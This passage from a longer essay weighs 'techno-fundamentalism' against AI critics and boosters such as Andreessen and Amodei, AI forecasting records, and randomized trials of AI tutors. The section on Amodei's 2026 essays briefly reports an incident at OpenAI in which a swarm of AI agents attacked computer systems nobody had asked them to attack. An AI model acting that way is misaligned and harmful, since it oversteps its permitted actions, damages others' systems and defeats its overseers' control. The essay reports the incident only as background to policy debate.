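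Her point is useful to, for example, a school board that is told "AI" will help its pupils. The board should ask which program is meant, what it would do, and how it compares with other uses of the money. Vaidhyanathan would want the same questions answered. Her point is weaker as an argument against the research, because scientists often begin with a conjecture and then test how far it holds. The label "AI" also fits better than it used to, since a single language model can now write an essay, fix a program and translate a letter, jobs that once needed separate systems.

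The review essay *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists, Tireless Bullshitters, and Persuasive Imposters*, which discusses *The AI Con*, traces today's chatbots to a 1950 experiment in which the mathematician Claude Shannon investigated patterns in writing and speech. This origin is consistent with the view that chatbots handle form without content, but it does not prove that view, since a technique may later do things that its first version gave no hint of.

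Bender and Hanna's most distinctive claim is that boosters and doomers are two sides of the same coin, because warning that a product might take over the world also advertises how powerful it is. Vaidhyanathan had made a similar observation in 2023, when he wrote that many of those warning about AI had enriched themselves by building it. The argument fits an executive who warns about a product while selling it, but it fits Eliezer Yudkowsky poorly. He is a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone and wants governments to stop its development. He may be mistaken, but someone promoting the industry would be unlikely to ask for a halt.

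Bender and Hanna differ from Vaidhyanathan mainly in whom they hold responsible. They describe AI hype as a con and concentrate on the companies behind it, while Vaidhyanathan spends more time on the public's willingness to trust.

### AI as an old dream and as a religion

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, examines the futures that technology billionaires and the thinkers around them hope for, including superintelligent machines and the settlement of space. He argues that these visions let the billionaires reduce complicated problems to questions of technology and treat the growth of their companies as a moral duty.

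Lawfare's review of the book calls "AI" and "transhumanist" new terms for older ambitions. Alchemists also dreamed of endless wealth and youth, and the Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II squandered his realm's money on their search for the Philosopher's Stone. The comparison is a good warning to anyone funding such ambitions, but an ambition's age doesn't show whether someone will eventually achieve it. People dreamed of flying for thousands of years before anyone built an airplane.

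Becker writes mostly about ends, while Vaidhyanathan writes about means. Becker's account does little to explain why a head teacher, who probably has no opinion about living forever, would buy an AI tutor for every pupil. It better explains why some investors would fund the tutor's maker for years without a profit.

Both kinds of criticism apply to the idea of getting AI right. Lawfare reports that Yudkowsky and his peers expect a "glorious transhumanist future" if humanity gets AI right, and extinction if it fails. Vaidhyanathan's criticism of fixing technology with more technology applies to someone who thinks that only a better-designed AI can protect people from AI, but not to someone who wants a law to halt the work, even if both expect the same catastrophe.

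Epstein, whose book calls tech the dominant religion of our time, applies the comparison to AI in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. He finds that AI has its own digital deities, moral codes and threats of damnation. He recalls that his teacher Sherwin Wine, an atheist rabbi, liked to say there was no God but that he had never said "there wouldn't be one in the future".

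The Social Science Research Council, an American nonprofit that supports research, has published similar essays. The introduction to a set in The Immanent Frame, its forum on religion, compares AI to a tent revival and treats it as the latest chapter in Noble's religion of technology. Its evidence is that AI enthusiasts resemble their predecessors in expecting a utopia, wanting to escape the limits of the body, and showing fervor for godlike beings such as a coming superintelligence. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), a Council essay published outside the forum, comes closest to Vaidhyanathan when it describes the dream that "the world is broken but that technology will fix it".

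Religious parallels like this are easy to find, even for well-founded fears. Warnings about climate change also feature a coming disaster, a call to repent and a list of sins, and the climate is warming. Calling a fear of AI "damnation" describes how people talk about it but doesn't show whether they have good reason to be afraid. The same Immanent Frame introduction makes a stronger point when it mentions the greenhouse gases that AI data centers emit and the fresh water and land they use, including land in Indigenous territories, because critics can measure these without knowing what anyone believes.

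### Sincere faith and commercial interest

These critics give two easily confused explanations for why people promote AI. One is that the promoters sincerely believe in it, and the other is that they profit from it. A review of books by Kate Crawford and Frank Pasquale in boundary 2 online favors the second, arguing that futurist hype about AI hides economic interests and market fundamentalism. Becker's account allows for both, since a billionaire who treats the growth of his own company as a moral duty would act the same way out of belief or self-interest.

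In *Antisocial Media*, Vaidhyanathan attributes Zuckerberg's conduct to faith. According to Inside Higher Ed, he considers Zuckerberg entirely sincere, and he suggests that Zuckerberg might have built something less dangerous if he had been "more committed to naked growth and less blinded by hubris" (p. 4). That suggestion is hard to believe. Facebook had grown to more than two billion users, and when its shares lost about $119 billion in a single day in July 2018, Vaidhyanathan himself dismissed the fall as a blip in a remarkable six-year rise. An owner who cared only about growth would have had little reason to build anything else.

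Gorwa (2019), in *The Last of the Unicorns*, made the related criticism that the book plays down capitalism and the market pressures on Facebook. His review opens with a story from November 2018, after the book came out, in which *The New York Times* revealed that Facebook had hired a public relations firm that tried to turn the attention of critics and regulators toward Google. Vaidhyanathan then wrote in Slate that Facebook was "just another normal sleazy American company".

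The Times story mattered because it reported that Facebook had hired a firm to discredit Google, which believing in Facebook gives nobody a reason to do. Either greed or sincere belief could explain most of the company's other conduct. For example, its Free Basics program let people in about 40 poorer countries use Facebook and a few other services without paying for data. A cynic would say that Facebook was recruiting customers. Vaidhyanathan told Democracy Now! that the company's leaders were "true believers" who thought humanity would be better off the more hours people spent on Facebook. Executives who believe that will do whatever enlarges the company, just as greedy ones would.

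To tell a sincere believer from a cynical seller, one has to look for cases where belief and profit would lead to different actions. Suppose the vendor of the truancy software runs a private trial and finds that a nurse in each school would do more good. A sincere believer in software would doubt the trial or start work on a better version. A cynical seller would accept the result and hide it from customers. Internal messages could show which happened, as could the vendor's own choices, such as whether its managers want the software in their children's school. Losing money would be weaker evidence of belief, since a company may lose money for years to make more later.

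The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil* reports that 98 percent of the technology industry's political donations went to Democrats in 2020, but that by late 2025 nearly three-quarters of its political spending went to Republicans. It attributes the shift to how much is at stake, with $670 billion of private investment going into AI in a single year. Elon Musk gave nearly half of the later total, and the rest was split about evenly between the parties. Even without him the change is large, and faith in technology doesn't obviously explain it. But a donor who wants to protect an investment in AI may also believe what the industry claims about the technology.

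Competition can lead people to act the same way without faith or greed. Vaidhyanathan told ProMarket that if he ran *The Wall Street Journal*, he could not in good conscience give up advertising that tracks its readers, because the paper would lose to its rivals. An AI company's managers could reason the same way about a product they privately doubted.

Commercial interest also doesn't explain the buyers well. The council gains nothing from the vendor's profits, and neither do parents who are relieved to hear about the software. Faith in technology may be a better explanation, though a council might also buy software because it is cheaper than staff or makes the council look modern. Since a con only works if people believe it, Vaidhyanathan's concept is most useful for explaining the buyers.

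The remedy depends on the diagnosis. If the people running a company are sincere but badly educated, as Vaidhyanathan thought Zuckerberg was, then history lessons and better arguments might help. If they are protecting their revenue, someone has to make their conduct expensive. Gorwa's example is Nestlé, which began to change how it marketed infant formula only after more than a decade of research and a seven-year global boycott. Even in 2018, when he still thought Facebook's leaders were sincere, Vaidhyanathan told Pacific Standard that the only effective protest was to shame the company's advertisers.

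## Whether the charge fits what AI companies and investors claim

Critics of the technology industry usually have to infer its beliefs from its conduct, but Marc Andreessen, an investor whose firm Andreessen Horowitz backs AI companies, has stated his directly. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) lists them in a long series of sentences that begin "We believe".

### Andreessen's creed

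Andreessen believes that "there is no material problem – whether created by nature or by technology" that more technology cannot solve, which comes very close to Vaidhyanathan's definition of techno-fundamentalism. He also calls AI "a universal problem solver".

His wording differs from the definition in two ways. He limits the claim to "material" problems, though he soon goes beyond that limit by offering the Internet as the cure for isolation. He also claims only that technology can solve these problems, not that it is the best way to solve them.

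Andreessen closes that gap by attacking the other remedies. His list of enemies includes "sustainability", "tech ethics", "risk management" and the precautionary principle, which Jensen wanted and Andreessen calls "deeply immoral". He writes that if someone holds AI back, the deaths it would have prevented are "a form of murder". Anyone who believes that has little reason to ask whether a nurse or a new law might work better than AI.

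Andreessen also pairs technology with markets, as Vaidhyanathan says techno-fundamentalists do. He writes that centralized planning "is doomed to fail" and that "Markets prevent monopolies and cartels". Ten months after he wrote this, Judge Mehta ruled that Google was a monopolist. Andreessen also tells readers to look up the Aral Sea as proof that communist countries ruin nature while technologically advanced ones improve it. But the Aral Sea shrank because Soviet planners diverted its rivers to irrigate cotton, so it is a better example of faith in technology without markets.

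A hostile commentary, *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'*, says Andreessen's "absolutist framing" shuts out disagreement and fact-checking. That is a little unfair, because he denies being a utopian, says he wants to test ideas empirically, and admits that machines take some choices away from people. He also offers evidence, including electric light, vaccines and the Green Revolution in farming. But the charge of techno-fundamentalism fits him well, because he lists only successes and prescribes more technology when a technology does harm, so it is hard to see what result would change his mind.

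Andreessen doesn't seem to have softened since. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to technology startups. On New Year's Day 2026, their firm reposted their 2023 podcast about the essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*. In June, Andreessen declared that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a human, had already arrived, as Hale (2026) reported in *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago'*.

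### Amodei's limits

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagined millions of copies of AI systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and asked what they might achieve within five to ten years. He hoped they would defeat most diseases. As a "dream scenario", he suggested that poorer countries' economies might grow by 20 percent a year.

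Promises that large invite the charge of techno-fundamentalism, but Amodei also asks how much extra intelligence would help with each task. He compares the problem to running an air force, where hiring more pilots achieves little if there are no more planes. He lists five things that intelligence cannot simply overcome:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells grow no faster for a clever biologist
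- missing data
- systems too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict
- human constraints, such as laws and habits
- the laws of physics

He writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", so he is most confident about biology and less so about poverty, where he expects corruption and weak institutions to get in the way. He sees "no strong reason" to believe that AI will by its nature favor democracy and peace, and he fears that it will help autocrats with propaganda and surveillance. He also warns against viewing "practical technological goals in essentially religious terms".

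Parts of the essay still fit Vaidhyanathan's description. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around most of these limits over time. He worries that people will fall further behind by "opting out" of AI's benefits. He rejects coercing them and suggests improving their understanding of science, adding that "perhaps AI itself can help us with this". Using AI to win over people who distrust AI is a small version of Vaidhyanathan's loop. Amodei also starts from the tool when he asks what AI could do about poverty. That is a reasonable subject for an essay on AI, but it is a different question from what would reduce poverty most for the same money.

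Amodei has since revised his view, mainly about danger and speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he described his earlier essay as the "dream" of a civilization that had already dealt with the risks, and turned to the risks themselves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found this entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before. At that point Amodei wanted only limited rules, but by June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that the modest measures his company had supported, such as transparency laws and controls on chip exports, "are not enough".

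The larger change came in September, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that in an incident at OpenAI a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" but outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

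The definition of techno-fundamentalism fits Amodei only in part. A techno-fundamentalist would have answered the agents' attack with a better agent, and Amodei does expect well-built AI to be "among our best tools" against careless or malicious AI. But he also wants laws, inspectors and slower work, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

His view of the benefits has changed much less, and he sometimes states it with fewer doubts. In the September essay's list of benefits, he writes that AI could "usher in a renaissance of democracy and freedom", but he leaves out the 2024 warning that AI might just as easily help their opponents.

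### What AI can do

People arguing about promises like these often fail to separate three claims: that AI can do a task, that doing the task solves a social problem, and that companies should decide how people use AI. A school might buy an AI tutor that can solve every algebra problem in the textbook and then find that its pupils know no more algebra than before. Even if they did learn more, the school might not want the vendor to decide what they study.

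Skeptics have been poor judges of what AI can do. The newsletter Understanding AI describes some who consider AI "practically useless", a view nobody can now defend. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with earlier forecasts. Those who had expected too little included AI researchers, the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events.

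Todd had been too cautious as well. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September of that year. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was among the few who had predicted such progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

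Company leaders did better than their reputation for hype suggests. Todd found that what they expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months. That helps explain why *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) found that only one of five settled predictions had come true by August. Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025. He missed the date, but by June 2026 he reported that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton missed by much more when he expected radiologists to be obsolete by 2021. The site picked these five predictions because they were high-profile, and five are too few to settle much either way.

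An employer may learn little about ordinary work from exam-style tests like FrontierMath. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is closer to ordinary work. They gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3 percent. It still falls short on more than half of the projects, but any case against AI that relied on the first figure became much weaker in those 13 months.

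In his 2024 essay *The AI We Deserve*, Morozov argued that critics who had counted on AI failing were in a difficult position. His point applies to Vaidhyanathan's 2023 column about students cheating and to the parts of Bender and Hanna's case that depend on chatbots continuing to perform poorly.

Some skeptics have changed their minds. De Neufville once wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he wrote that AI agents were close to human performance. By August 2026 they held five of the top ten places in a major forecasting tournament. A critic who refused to reconsider after results like these would share the fault Vaidhyanathan finds in techno-fundamentalists, who hold their belief regardless of the evidence.

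### Doing the exercises and learning the subject

The social effects have come more slowly. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, as most forecasters expected. The *Machines of Loving Grace Tracker*, an unofficial site by AI Progress Tracker, scores the world's progress toward 18 of Amodei's predictions. At the end of November 2026 the average was about 18 out of 100, with 31 for preventing infectious disease, 10 for getting treatments to poor countries and 5 for economic growth. The scores don't show that Amodei was wrong, because they are the site's own judgments and his five to ten years begin only once AI reaches the level he describes. But they roughly match his own doubts about which problems intelligence can solve.

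Education is a better place to test whether AI that does a task well also helps solve a social problem, because researchers can assign an AI tutor at random and measure what pupils learn. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes a trial with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some classes practiced mathematics with their usual materials, others used GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window, and a third group used a version of GPT-4 that was given teacher-written hints and instructed not to give away the answer.

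Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher on the practice problems than those without AI, and students with the guarded tutor scored 127 percent higher. Everyone then took an exam without AI. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practiced without AI, apparently because they had let the chatbot do their thinking. Students who had used the guarded tutor did about as well as those who had practiced without AI.

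The AI had done the task, but the students had learned less or no more. A better model might not have helped, since a chatbot that gets every exercise right gives a tired student even more reason to copy. The teachers' hints and the rule against giving answers prevented the harm but did not produce a measurable gain on the exam.

A World Bank trial in Nigeria, which De Simone and colleagues reported in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* in 2025, had a better result. From several hundred students in their first year of senior secondary school, the researchers randomly chose some to attend six weeks of after-school sessions, where they practiced English with Microsoft's Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, while teachers guided them. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with the other students' scores, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th.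 On a combined test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, the gain was 0.31 standard deviations.

The researchers equated this to between one and a half and two years of ordinary schooling, a figure that is large partly because students were learning so little in an ordinary year. More importantly, the comparison group had no after-school sessions, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the software from that of extra hours with a teacher. Comparing an AI tutor with more teaching would require another group with the same hours and teachers but no chatbot.

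Kestin and colleagues came closer to that comparison in a 2025 trial with 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student took one lesson at home with an AI tutor and another in a class built around group problem-solving, which is among the better ways to teach physics. The students learned more from the AI tutor, and in less time. This is evidence that software can beat a good alternative, but it covers two lessons, with a test right afterward, at a university that selects for students who are good at studying alone.

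A newer trial combined software with human tutors. In late 2025 Google and Eedi, a British company that teaches mathematics online, tested a Google model with 165 pupils in English-speaking secondary schools in Britain. Human tutors checked the model's messages before pupils saw them. Pupils who received these checked messages solved about 66 percent of new problems on the next topic, compared with about 61 percent for pupils who had worked with human tutors alone. The trial and the difference were both small, but the result suggests that schools do not always have to choose between software and staff.

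These trials support the moderate view that AI can help pupils learn when it is designed for learning and an adult supervises its use. That is useful to a school with too few teachers, but a council would need another way to help a girl who misses school to look after her small brother.

### Who decides what AI is for

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, raised the same difficulty in a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they said that solving problems had only ever been a proxy for the real goal, understanding, and that AI companies were harming mathematics by treating its famous problems as benchmarks.

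The medalists concede the companies' main point, so their complaint is hard to dismiss as wounded pride. It resembles the result from Turkey, where finished exercises stopped being a sign of learning once a machine could do them. But their argument has limits. An engineer who relies on a theorem may only need to know that it is true, even if no one finds the proof enlightening. Mathematicians can also study a machine's proof afterward and learn from it.

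The declaration is also about who sets the goals. A company has good reason to pick famous problems, because solving one shows the public how strong its model is. A mathematician might prefer help with an obscure question that would make a whole subject clearer. The model's ability does not determine which of them should choose. In *The AI We Deserve*, Morozov similarly asked what AI might have become if the military and big business had not shaped its aims.

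Andreessen would leave the choice to buyers and sellers, but Amodei writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". Berkowitz (2026) reports, in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, that Amodei's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked for a national law that could block unsafe models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed Amodei's call to slow down. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya replied that Amodei was arguing for concentrating "enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, criticized Amodei for asking too little.

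Palihapitiya's suspicion is reasonable, since rules that are expensive to follow can protect the largest companies. But Amodei's proposals would also bind Anthropic, and a company that wanted to decide everything for itself would be unlikely to invite outside evaluators. Berkowitz has the more practical doubt that, with so much money at stake, companies may not restrain themselves unless they know their competitors will too.

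In the June essay, Amodei compared lawmakers to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. When public institutions are that slow, companies end up writing the rules, which is an example of what Vaidhyanathan calls public failure. Google mostly took advantage of such a failure, whereas Amodei is asking the government to fix one. But his proposals deal mainly with how safely and how fast companies build AI. They don't cover whether a school should buy an AI tutor, and they wouldn't give its teachers any say in how the tutor works.

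### Confidence with a record behind it

Boosters have a good reply to the charge of blind faith. They can say that many of their predictions came true sooner than critics expected, and that sensible people base their confidence in any tool on its record. Thierer made a similar case for technology in general. The reply succeeds for claims about what AI can do, since someone who expected rapid progress in 2024 and expects more now is following the evidence.

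The record is much weaker evidence for claims about learning, poverty or democracy. A high score in mathematics did not predict that a chatbot would lower exam results in Turkey, and a country cannot use a benchmark to decide who ought to control a technology.

Boosters can also argue that refusing a useful tool does harm. In the September essay, Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, and that he survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. Critics who ask for delay should take such deaths seriously, because people who die waiting for a treatment are easy to overlook. The Nigerian students would also have lost something if their schools had rejected Copilot on principle.

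Vaidhyanathan's concept allows this reply, because someone who weighs the harm of refusing a tool against the harm of using it is already comparing alternatives. Amodei does some of this when he accepts slower progress toward cures in return for time to make AI safer. Andreessen counts the deaths that delay would cause and calls the delay murder, but he doesn't count those that might result from moving too fast.
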